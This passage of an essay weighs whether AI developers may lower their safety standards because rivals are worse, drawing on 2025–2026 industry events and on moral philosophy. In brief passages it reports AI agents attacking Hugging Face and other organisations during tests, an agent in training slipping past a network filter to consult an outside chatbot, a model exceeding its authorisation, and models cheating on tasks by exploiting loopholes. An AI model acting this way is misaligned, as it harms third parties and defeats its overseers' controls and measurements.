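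The policy also provides some of the best evidence for a race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count a total of 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. But these frameworks take little effort to publish, and OpenAI's also included an escape clause.

### Exceptions for rivals and for weapons

OpenAI revised its equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may now adjust its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The promise to announce adjustments is useful because outsiders would know about them. The check on overall risk is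 weaker than it sounds, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may add little to the total, and a fairly large adjustment could pass.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained at the time that the company was quietly reducing its commitments. He was objecting to a different change in the same revision, one that cut back testing of fine-tuned versions of its models.

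In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that list in February 2025. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, justified the change in a company post, saying that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch condemned the decision.

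Google's argument differs from Anthropic's in that it concerned competition from other states. Google did not claim that another American company would otherwise make the same weapons less safely. It also had an obvious commercial incentive to make the change, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to defence work in late 2024. Google's staff had forced management to accept the limit in 2018, but apparently could not defend it seven years later.

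Some limits of this kind survive competition. Anthropic refused terms that would have let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk" (Fortune, 2026).

### Money from the Gulf

Anthropic had previously turned down Saudi money, but in July 2025 Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar because it needed the capital to keep up. In the internal message, which WIRED obtained, he acknowledged that this would enrich "dictators" and wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle on which to run a business. The American Bazaar quotes him as adding, "I really wish we weren't in this position." The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares the message with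 his earlier argument that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

The investment followed that September, when Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, co-led the $30 billion round that Anthropic announced in February 2026, and the Qatari fund took part again. The Qatari fund then joined a third round, of $65 billion, which valued the company at $965 billion, Zawya reports.

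Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* accused Anthropic's leaders of changing their position. The accusation was correct, and Amodei more or less admitted it. Whether the company needed the Gulf money in particular matters more for the dilemma. Amazon, Goldman Sachs and many venture capital firms were investing too, and by November 2026 investors wanted several times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale. But Amodei could not have known that in July 2025. Nobody outside the company can tell how much less computing power it would have bought without the Gulf funds, so it is impossible to say whether giving up this scruple changed its competitive position.

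Any influence that investors gain is also hard to see from outside. A shareholder without a vote can still have influence if the company expects to ask it for money again, and Anthropic went back to Qatar twice within a year.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the evidence of developers holding back comes from the second half of 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks afterwards, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

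Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's wider pause in September came after an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

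Fear of regulators or lawsuits could explain these pauses just as well as scruples could. Axios reported that by September OpenAI was facing a Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because outsiders had not seen the model and OpenAI could have released it anyway. But the decision came about a week after the September breach, and few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the only one of these decisions that the developer says was not a response to a security incident, although it also followed a summer of incidents.

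The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim that a careful developer will lose the race. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after its delayed training run resumed. By 19 November it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. In his AI newsletter that day, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that this model matched Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest, on Epoch's index. OpenAI had stopped training twice and dropped a release, and it was still level with one of its closest rivals. This may be partly because Anthropic was pausing some of its own work in August. OpenAI's position is also weak evidence of how a developer would fare after a six-month pause, which no leading developer has tried.

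No one can know what would have happened if the developers had chosen differently, because no company has tested the alternative. If Anthropic had kept its pledge and one day stopped because of it, competitors might have overtaken it, as Kaplan expected, or governments might have become alarmed and acted, as Williams and Freund thought possible.

Motives are just as hard to establish. Companies tend to blame their rivals when they give something up and to credit their principles when they hold back, and they would do so whether or not it was true. Private messages are somewhat better evidence than published policies, because the senders did not expect the public to read them. Altman's email of 2015 and Amodei's message of 2025 suggest that the worry about who develops transformative AI first is sincere. But sincere worry can also make a leader too ready to believe that further concessions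 are necessary.

In most of these cases, developers gave up a written rule about future conduct, and the restraint they kept took the form of decisions made at the time. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and it used that freedom in August and November. But a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know in advance what Anthropic will do, and it can't learn that from knowing that Anthropic is free to pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back together only if each is confident enough that the other will stop.

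### Anthropic as a listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock in the largest stock market debut on record, and a private placement brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The company should therefore need the Gulf funds less than it did in 2025, but it has taken on shareholders who will judge it on its results.

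Those shareholders have paid for very rapid growth. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, up $10 billion in a month. A six-week halt to growth at that rate would leave annualized revenue about $15 billion lower than expected. November's delay presumably cost much less, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but unhappy investors can now push down the share price. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) predicts that pressure for profits will test the company's commitment to put humanity's benefit first.

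Outside shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders to demand more speed, however. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), but a special class of stock gives them 50.1% of the votes. Amazon and Alphabet, among the largest investors, hold non-voting shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance their shareholders' interests with the public good. Investors will find it hard to stop the founders from delaying a model for safety's sake, and equally hard to make them delay one.

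Anthropic's financial obligations may constrain its founders more than votes do. One equipment lease commits the company to about $125 billion in rent over five years, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. It owes that rent even when it isn't training models.

The main check on the founders is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says its five trustees have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security and are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock whose only important feature is the power to elect directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this power was to grow in stages, from electing one of five directors to electing three. The trust can now elect or remove a majority of the board.

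Of the four powers over a developer, this one comes closest to ownership. The trustees do not run the company day to day and cannot order it to halt a training run, but they can replace the people who can. That is a drastic step, and a slow one when leads last only weeks. The trustees also have to know that something is wrong before they can act on it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief them regularly, and they can request an outside review of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewer.

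The trustees have one power that bears directly on the dilemma. Williams and Freund explain that the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model partly on the grounds that it adds little danger when similar models already exist. This gives five people with no financial stake a say over the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to find persuasive. But the requirement is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the board can change after only consulting the trust. If the directors did so over the trustees' objections, the trustees would have to decide whether to remove them.

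## Whether "someone worse will do it" justifies lowering one's own standards

A developer that releases a risky model because similar ones are already available is relying on replaceability, the claim that if one party doesn't do something, another will. Two of the best-known discussions of this claim, both from the 1970s, concern a scientist who could take a job developing chemical weapons.

### George and the weapons laboratory

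Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, imagines George, a new chemistry PhD who can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that the job would otherwise go to someone without such scruples who would push it forward faster. He wants George to have the job partly because the other candidate's zeal worries him.

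A utilitarian, who judges an act by how much happiness it produces overall, would tell George to accept the job because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go a little more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and that a utilitarian is also wrong to find it obvious.

Williams objects to negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves. On this view, George's opposition to chemical weapons is one preference among many, and he should set it aside if refusing to work on them would let a more eager chemist do more harm. But George may have built his life around that opposition. Williams says that demanding he abandon his convictions because of what a stranger would otherwise do is an attack on his integrity.

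Williams doesn't think people should always put integrity first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, though he again denies that this is obvious. He doesn't fully explain why Jim's case differs from George's, but suggests it may matter that the people at risk are real and standing in front of Jim.

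A developer that expects a careless rival to cause a catastrophe will think it is in Jim's position, with far more lives at stake. But Jim knows what the soldiers will do if he refuses, whereas the developer is guessing about both its rival and the danger. Jim also came into the square by accident, while OpenAI and Anthropic chose to enter the race. It is hard to say what integrity means for a company, since it has no life to build around a conviction. The argument from integrity applies more naturally to the people who run the company or work there, any of whom could refuse as George did.

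### When it makes no difference who does it

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover is more sympathetic to the scientist who takes the job. He distinguishes the excuse that an act will make only a small difference from the excuse that it will make none.

He answers the first with a story about a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The following week they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but no bandit has taken enough from any one villager for the loss to be noticeable. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, everyone who contributes is responsible for a share of it, however small. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

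Some small contributions make no difference to the outcome. A vote, for example, changes the result of an election only if it makes or breaks a tie. But the risk of a catastrophe can grow bit by bit, even though the catastrophe itself either happens or doesn't. If five developers each shorten their tests and each add one percentage point to the risk, any of them can call its own contribution negligible, yet together they have added almost five points.

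The second excuse is harder to answer, because if a replacement would do exactly the same thing, the total harm stays the same. Glover thinks the usual reply, "What if everyone reasoned like that?", fails because the full question is what would happen if every scientist whose refusal would change nothing took the job, and the answer is still that nothing would change. Versions of the test that ignore what other people will do can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country in a nuclear standoff might disarm alone and face destruction. This supports developers that see no point in stopping unless others stop too.

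*Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, offers the reply that it can be unfair not to do one's part even when doing it would change nothing. That would count against a developer that quietly drops a test while its competitors keep theirs. The objection would be weaker if the competitors had never done the test.

Glover prefers to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses the weapons job might find more useful work, which the other candidates probably wouldn't have looked for. Refusing could also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, while accepting could raise it. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, he has to keep up a deception that may spread into the rest of his life.

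The side effects that matter most for AI are those Glover calls spirals. When people lose confidence in a currency, fewer buy it, which reduces confidence further. Similarly, if one developer cuts a test because its rivals are cutting theirs, the rivals have another reason to cut more. "Someone else will do it" then becomes true partly because so many people act on it. Glover admits that nobody can say exactly where a spiral starts or how fast it will go. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they watch one another closely, so one developer's decision is likely to have much more influence than one vote or one chemist's choice of job.

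Glover accepts the argument if the side effects still don't outweigh the benefits of taking the job. He thinks that refusing merely to avoid being the one who does it puts one's own clean hands ahead of other people's welfare. Williams disagrees with him here. The disagreement may rarely arise for a frontier developer, because its decisions are so public and have so many side effects that it can seldom truthfully claim to make no difference.

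### Dirty hands

Williams and Glover both ask whether the act is right. Michael Walzer, in *Political Action* (1973), thinks an act can be right overall and still be a wrong for which the person is guilty. He calls this the problem of dirty hands. Someone has dirty hands if they do a real wrong because every alternative is worse.

He first describes a good candidate who ought to win an election but can do so only by promising school building contracts to a dishonest local party boss. The candidate's supporters admire him because he hates such deals, but they hope he will make this one. In the second example, a new leader who has promised to end a colonial war must decide whether to order the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are about to go off in apartment buildings. The leader gives the order, although he believes torture is always wrong.

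Walzer thinks that a leader who does this should do more than feel sad about it. He broke a rule that still applies to him, so he is guilty and should accept a penalty. Walzer compares this to civil disobedience, in which people break a law for moral reasons and submit to the punishment. But hardly anyone punishes politicians for wrongs of this kind.

In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Max Weber distinguished two ethics (summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*). Under the ethic of conviction (or "ultimate ends"), a person does what is right and leaves the results to God. Under the ethic of responsibility, a person has to answer for the foreseeable results. Weber thought that politics required the second, because politics works through violence, and that the politician who chose it would suffer for the choice. But a politician who punishes himself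 does little to solve the problem.

People who want to ban superintelligence whatever other countries do may sound as though they follow the first ethic, and Anthropic sounds as though it follows the second when it says that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weber drew the contrast too starkly. People who believe in absolute prohibitions also care about consequences, and people who reject them need not care only about consequences. Someone could refuse ever to train a model to deceive its users and still decide everything else by weighing the likely results.

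Walzer objects that Weber's suffering politician decides for himself how much he should suffer for the wrong he has done. In Walzer's terms, Amodei's regret about seeking Gulf money is some evidence that he saw a wrong in it, which is better than pretending that his hands were clean. But a company can express regret without giving anything up. A developer that believed it owed something for the wrong might publish which limit it had dropped and why, let outsiders decide what it owed, and restore the limit as soon as it could.

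Some philosophers reject the idea as incoherent because it seems to make the same act both wrong and not wrong. Kai Nielsen, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks people in these situations should simply choose the lesser evil, and that they may feel guilty afterwards without being guilty. Absolutists remove the paradox in the opposite way, by saying that nobody should ever order the torture.

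Walzer's defenders could say that morality bears on every decision but that some other necessity occasionally outweighs it. They could also say that morality itself contains both rights and a concern for consequences, which can clash in an emergency. Neither defence is wholly convincing, but a developer can act without settling the question, because Nielsen and Walzer could recommend the same act. They would differ about what comes afterwards. A developer that believes its old limit still applies has a reason to return to it when the pressure eases, while one that believes it did nothing wrong has no particular reason to do so.

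In 1973 Walzer thought politicians often had good reason to do wrong to avoid a worse outcome. By 2004, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed this only when a community's survival was at stake. On the later standard, a developer could not justify a serious wrong by pointing to lost revenue or to falling a few weeks behind a rival. It would have to show that the rival's victory threatened something close to the destruction of a society, and that the wrong would make a real difference to who won.

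### Taking money from an authoritarian state

When Anthropic sought money from Gulf funds, it could have argued that they would invest in AI anyway. Arms sellers make a similar argument. After the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the source was "a rather immaterial point", since the police could buy it from the United States. Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*.

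Christensen argues that selling weapons to a regime can do harm even if someone else would have sold to it. An extra seller can push prices down, so that the regime buys more weapons than it otherwise would. He also argues that a sale can harm the regime's victims through what it expresses. If another seller would have supplied the same weapons, the physical harm replaces harm that would have happened anyway, but the expressive harm adds to it.

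Christensen also discusses Victor Tadros's variation on the story of Jim, in which the soldier will kill one villager if Jim doesn't, and offers Jim jelly beans to do it. The villager would be no worse off, but it would surely be wrong for Jim to accept. Christensen points out that Jim would be using the man's death to get the jelly beans, while an arms exporter gets paid even if nobody ever fires the weapons. But he thinks the exporter may still be treating other people's misfortune as an opportunity for gain.

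An AI developer that accepts a regime's investment is further removed from the harm than a company that sells the regime weapons. The regime gets a financial return and some respectability. It could perhaps have earned the return from a rival developer, but it could not so easily have gained the respectability from a company with a worse reputation. Dissidents have some reason to feel let down when a company praises democracy and then welcomes their government as a shareholder.

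The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related case in the Congo, where armed groups exploited the food and medicine that aid agencies brought into refugee camps. The agencies had to choose between abandoning the refugees and contributing to harm by others. Jennifer Rubenstein calls this having "spattered hands", because the agencies don't intend the harm. A developer that takes a dictator's money for computing power has a weaker excuse than an aid agency, since it profits from the arrangement, but its act is less serious than ordering torture.

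Most importantly for the race, the developer could take the money and go on testing its models as carefully as before. It could no longer do so if the money came with votes, early access to models, or an expectation that the company would keep quiet about its investor.

### Shortening a safety test

A developer plans to spend six weeks testing whether its new model stays within its instructions. A competitor is about to release a similar model after hardly any testing, so the developer cuts its own test to two weeks. It might defend the cut by saying a poorly tested model was coming out anyway.

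But the developer's model adds its own risk to the competitor's. If the competitor's model carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the developer's independently carries 1% after a full test, the combined risk is about 6%. If cutting the test raises the developer's risk to 5%, the combined risk is almost 10%. The defence is much stronger if, as Polborn assumes, the least restricted system already sets the risk for everyone. It is also stronger if an early release would keep the more dangerous model off the market, although the developer would need some evidence for that.

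George's case shows another problem with this argument. The best reason for giving George the job is that he would work with less zeal than the other candidate. If he accepts but works just as hard for fear of losing the post, his family still benefits, but the weapons arrive as soon as they would have without him. A developer that cuts its safety work to its rival's level has done much the same. Taking Gulf money is more like George accepting a salary from people he disapproves of while still working slowly.

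As the two-developer example showed, a developer may sometimes have reason to take slightly less care. But each cut reduces the safety margin that made its victory worth having.

### Which scruples a developer can trade

A developer can give up a scruple if the reason for preferring that developer to its rivals would still hold. Someone who prefers a developer because it is less likely to cause an accident can tolerate its taking money from Gulf states, at least if the investors gain no influence, but the same money matters more if the reason is that the developer will keep AI out of the hands of dictators. Amodei had argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, so the investment bore closely on one of Anthropic's own reasons for wanting to lead.

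Dishonesty is harder to justify this way than other lapses. A developer that openly shortens a test becomes less safe, but outsiders can still compare it with its rivals. If it hides the change, they can't tell whether their reason for preferring it is true. A similar worry applies to Walzer's candidate, since some people support him only because they think he doesn't make deals. A developer that secretly breaks the law creates the same problem for anyone who mainly fears power that nobody can check.

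A series of trades can end badly even if each one is acceptable. Cutting one day from a six-week test makes almost no difference, but forty-two such cuts eliminate the test. Each time, a developer may reason, as the bandits did about a single bean, that the loss is too small to matter. It would do better to compare its standards with those it had when it entered the race, as well as with its rivals' current ones.

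The reason for accepting a wrong can also stop applying. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project when he no longer believed in his reason for joining. A developer that joined the race to keep out someone worse should be able to say what would make it leave.

### When every competitor says the same

Every frontier developer can claim that the others are worse. If they all lower their standards for that reason, they all become more dangerous, even if none of them lied. Tan's Saviour's Trap is a version of this problem.

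The obvious reply is that some developers who claim to be safer than their competitors are right. Developers differ in how careful they are, and a true claim is still true when a competitor makes the same claim falsely. Glover's rejection of the "what if everyone did it?" test supports this reply. A patient shouldn't ignore a surgeon's claim to be the safer choice just because a quack makes the same claim.

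The reply is good as far as it goes, but it isn't enough to be right without having checked the evidence. Christensen imagines an official who approves an arms sale without looking at the evidence. The sale makes no difference, and the evidence would have shown that, but the official still seems to have acted wrongly. A developer that has never compared its safety work with its rivals' is in the same position, even if it happens to be the safest. Every developer has an interest in concluding that it is the safest, so it should want people without that interest to make the comparison.

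A developer that is right to argue "someone worse will do it" also has to consider the competitors that will copy the argument when it isn't true of them. Bernard Williams notes that a good act can set a bad precedent only when people wrongly think their own situation is relevantly similar, but that the effect is real even though it rests on confusion. He dismisses it in George's case because George is too obscure to set an example. Anthropic is well known, and Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use its weaker pledge as an excuse. The safest developer therefore has to count the harm done by less safe developers that borrow its argument, which may be greater than the benefit of its own extra speed.

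Glover suggests, partly as a joke, that people who accept the argument should sometimes keep quiet about it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) explains the worry that, if the argument became popular, people would use it to rationalise all sorts of terrible behaviour. Secrecy is a poor option for a frontier developer, because internal messages can leak, as Amodei's about Gulf money did. Rivals can also see when a new model comes out sooner than a full round of testing would allow, and they will judge from that what standards they need to keep.

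## Whether outsiders may back the less scrupulous party

Outsiders affect which frontier developer gets ahead, although they do not decide how long its safety tests last. Researchers build the models, investors and customers pay for them, and voters and officials shape the law. If the most careful developer looks likely to lose, these outsiders may be tempted to strengthen a laxer one to keep someone worse from winning.

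Outsiders could back the less scrupulous party in several ways that are easy to confuse. An investor could put money into a lax developer because the careful one has little chance of finishing first. A shareholder in the careful developer could urge it to take less care, which would lower the best standards in the field. A voter or official could side with a flawed government or a flawed company in a dispute between the two. This last choice usually concerns who should hold a power, and may have little effect on who finishes first.

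### A race between three developers

Suppose a careful developer has a 10% chance of winning, a lax one 40% and a reckless one 50%. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if the careful developer wins, 15% if the lax one does and 40% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 26.5%, and 20 percentage points of that come from the reckless developer.

By funding the lax developer, a group of investors can raise its chance of winning by ten percentage points and lower the reckless developer's chance by the same amount. The same money would shift only two points to the careful developer, which is too far behind to use it well.

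| | Careful wins | Lax wins | Reckless wins | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 10% | 40% | 50% | 26.5% |
| Back the careful developer | 12% | 40% | 48% | 25.8% |
| Back the lax developer | 10% | 50% | 40% | 24.0% |
| Back the lax developer, and cutting corners spreads | 10% | 50% | 40% | 27.0% |

In the last row, the careful and lax developers both conclude that cutting corners attracts money, and their risks rise to 10% and 20%. The investors have then made things worse than if they had not invested. The benefit of investing disappears once both risks rise by a little over four percentage points.

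Each point the careful developer takes from the reckless one lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points, compared with 0.25 for each point the lax developer takes. Backing the lax developer looks better only because the same money gains it five times as many points.

It also matters whose chances shrink as the lax developer's grow. The lax developer probably hires from the same pool as the careful one and sells to many of the same customers. If more than about five of the lax developer's ten extra points come from the careful developer, the investors would have done better to back the careful one. If more than about seven do, the investors have raised the overall risk.

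Urging the careful developer to relax its precautions has the same problem. Suppose doing so doubles its chance of winning to 20% and its own risk to 10%. If the extra ten percentage points come from the reckless developer's chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 24.0%. If they come from the lax developer's, the overall risk stays at 26.5%, and the field loses its best example of caution without becoming any safer.

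No single employee moves ten points. But someone who moved a hundredth of a point from the reckless developer to the lax one would lower the risk by 0.0025 points, which would save 200,000 lives on average if the catastrophe killed everyone. People who believe numbers like these find it hard to turn down a job on principle. But anyone who misjudges which developer is more reckless does harm on the same scale.

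### Lesser evils and complicity

A lesser-evil argument admits that an option is bad and recommends it because the alternatives are worse. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) developed a theory of such choices with humanitarian work in mind, where aid workers may have to supply a warlord to feed the people he controls. They hold that contributing to someone else's wrong, though still wrong in itself, may be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good.

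"The only way" is a hard condition to meet. In the example, backing the careful developer also lowers the risk, by 0.7 points instead of 2.5, with much less complicity. An investor therefore has to justify backing the lax developer by the extra 1.8-point reduction, which depends on guesses about how much effect the money will have.

*Complicity and Moral Accountability* (Mellema 2016) denies that complicity can be excused in this way, arguing that the contributing action that makes someone an accomplice is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin can agree that something blameworthy remains, since they want people to recognise that a lesser evil is still an evil and not to plead pure intentions. Their position resembles Walzer's view of dirty hands, except that here someone else commits the main wrong.

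In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a short summary of their book, Lepora and Goodin describe complicity as making a secondary contribution to a wrong that remains someone else's. People who cooperate in a wrong commit it jointly and share full responsibility, while those whose involvement has no causal effect, such as some who merely overlook a wrong, are less than complicit. Lepora and Goodin think that knowingly contributing is enough for complicity, even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. A researcher who joins a lax developer hoping to reform it can therefore be complicit in what it does.

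Reagle's *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out Lepora and Goodin's measure of a helper's blame as a formula. It multiplies the badness of the wrong by the helper's responsibility and the size of the contribution, then adds responsibility multiplied by shared purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a great deal but bears no blame, because the teller's responsibility is zero. Most AI researchers have other job offers, so few could say they were forced to help.

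How much someone contributes to a wrong depends partly on how many of the likely ways it could happen require their act. Being replaceable makes their contribution smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If all four marksmen in a firing squad hit the prisoner's heart, no single shot makes the difference, but any one of them would have if the other rifles had jammed. Lepora and Goodin judge the act by what the marksman could have expected beforehand, so he can't excuse himself afterwards by saying that the other bullets would have killed the prisoner anyway.

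A contribution also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of causes or if nobody can undo it. A customer who pays a lax developer each month can cancel. An investor can sell the shares, but the developer keeps the computers it has already bought with the money. An engineer who switches off a safeguard the night before a release is closer to the harm than the customer or the investor. A shareholder who urges a careful developer to relax its standards may even help plan the change, whereas most customers have no part in the planning.

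All of this assumes that the developer is doing something wrong. People who think it is permissible to build transformative AI with reasonable care won't consider someone complicit for working for the careful developer, but those who think nobody may impose such a risk on the whole world will consider anyone who supports any of the three complicit.

### What support rewards, and what it gives up

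The table's last row is the main practical objection to backing the lax developer. The reply is that support can also encourage developers to be safer. If the reckless developer sees money flowing to a somewhat safer competitor and cuts its own risk from 40% to 30% to win some back, the overall risk falls to 20%. The effect depends on why developers think the support was given. Investors who say nothing about safety and buy after a fast release will probably encourage faster releases.

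Supporters also have the most influence before the race is over. Researchers can stand up to their managers while they are hard to replace, but they will be much easier to replace if AI takes over most AI research. A winner with lasting control wouldn't need its investors either. Anyone who plans to back a lax developer now and reform it later should try to get the reforms first, preferably in a form the board can't change the following year.

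But outsiders would also have no influence over a reckless developer that won the race. The objection is therefore stronger when the alternative is a careful winner, or a race that gives no winner lasting control.

Backing nobody might mean staying out altogether, which leaves the overall risk in the example at 26.5%. Staying out makes one less complicit, and it may also protect one's judgement, since an official who has promoted a developer is in a poor position to inspect it. Backing nobody might also mean working to restrain all the developers. If that effort only reduced the reckless developer's risk from 40% to 30%, the overall risk would be 21.5%, lower than backing any one developer achieves in the table. The effort could also achieve nothing.

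### The alliance with Stalin

Britain and the United States made a choice of this kind during the Second World War. Stalin had killed millions of his own people, and in 1939 he had divided Poland with Hitler. But when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Churchill promised help the same evening, despite his lifelong opposition to communism, and American supplies followed. The lesser-evil argument was unusually strong in this case because Hitler had already conquered much of Europe and Britain could not defeat him alone. Soviet forces went on to inflict most of Germany's losses. Harry Truman, then a senator, suggested helping whichever side was losing so that the two would kill as many of each other as possible, but this would have risked a German victory.

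The Allies also did things for Stalin that the war against Hitler didn't obviously require. In 1943, Germany announced that it had found mass graves of Polish officers at Katyn. The British government kept from the public a diplomat's report that pointed to Soviet guilt, though it could at least argue that an open quarrel would have endangered the alliance. After Germany surrendered, British and American troops forcibly returned Soviet citizens, and the Soviet authorities sent many of them to labour camps. Lepora and Goodin's criteria distinguish these handovers from sending tanks in 1941, because the handovers contributed directly and irreversibly to a different wrong, and Hitler was already dead.

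Stalin's victory left much of eastern Europe under communist rule for more than forty years. The Western allies could accept that risk partly because they kept their own armies and economies and could contain him afterwards. Supporters of a developer that gained lasting control would have no comparable way to contain it. Churchill also knew what Hitler was doing, whereas an outsider choosing between developers has to compare forecasts of what each would do. The alliance with Stalin shows that backing a very bad party can be right, but it is a poor precedent for backing one that nobody could later resist.

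Limiting help to its purpose is also useful when a company and a government are in conflict, because an outsider can support each side on different questions. Someone could support Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance without thinking that Anthropic alone should decide when a model is too dangerous. They could also support a law that lets the government halt a dangerous training run while opposing the Pentagon's terms.

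But a government can use a power for purposes its supporters never intended. The government officially labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company's refusal, and it might use a power to stop training similarly. Distrust of the current administration is a weaker reason to leave a company unchecked, because an administration can lose an election and the company's control might last much longer.

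### How an outsider can tell who is more scrupulous

The example gave the risks, whereas real outsiders have ratings to help them judge. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best known. For its July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

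Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The gap is hard to interpret. The institute behind the index averages the experts' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts disagreed by more than the gap. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the summer's security incidents. It is also a campaigning organisation, and called for a pause in AI development in 2023.

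The index's "existential safety" category is the closest to the risk of catastrophe in the example, and no company scored above a C- in it. The index is therefore better at identifying companies with hardly any safety programme than at ranking the leaders. For example, the experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but the index is much less help to an investor choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI.

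It is also hard to tell the leading companies apart by how well they keep their promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. They also found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match what their companies did.

Direct tests of the models produce different rankings. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But when Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in the material that models were reading, Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon resisted them best. A single grade for Google would therefore hide from customers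 how much its results vary by model and test.

Some ratings measure only openness. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Changed criteria may explain part of the fall. Anthropic and OpenAI ranked in the middle, far below IBM, which scored 95. An open developer can still be dangerous, but if a developer discloses little, outsiders can't check its other claims.

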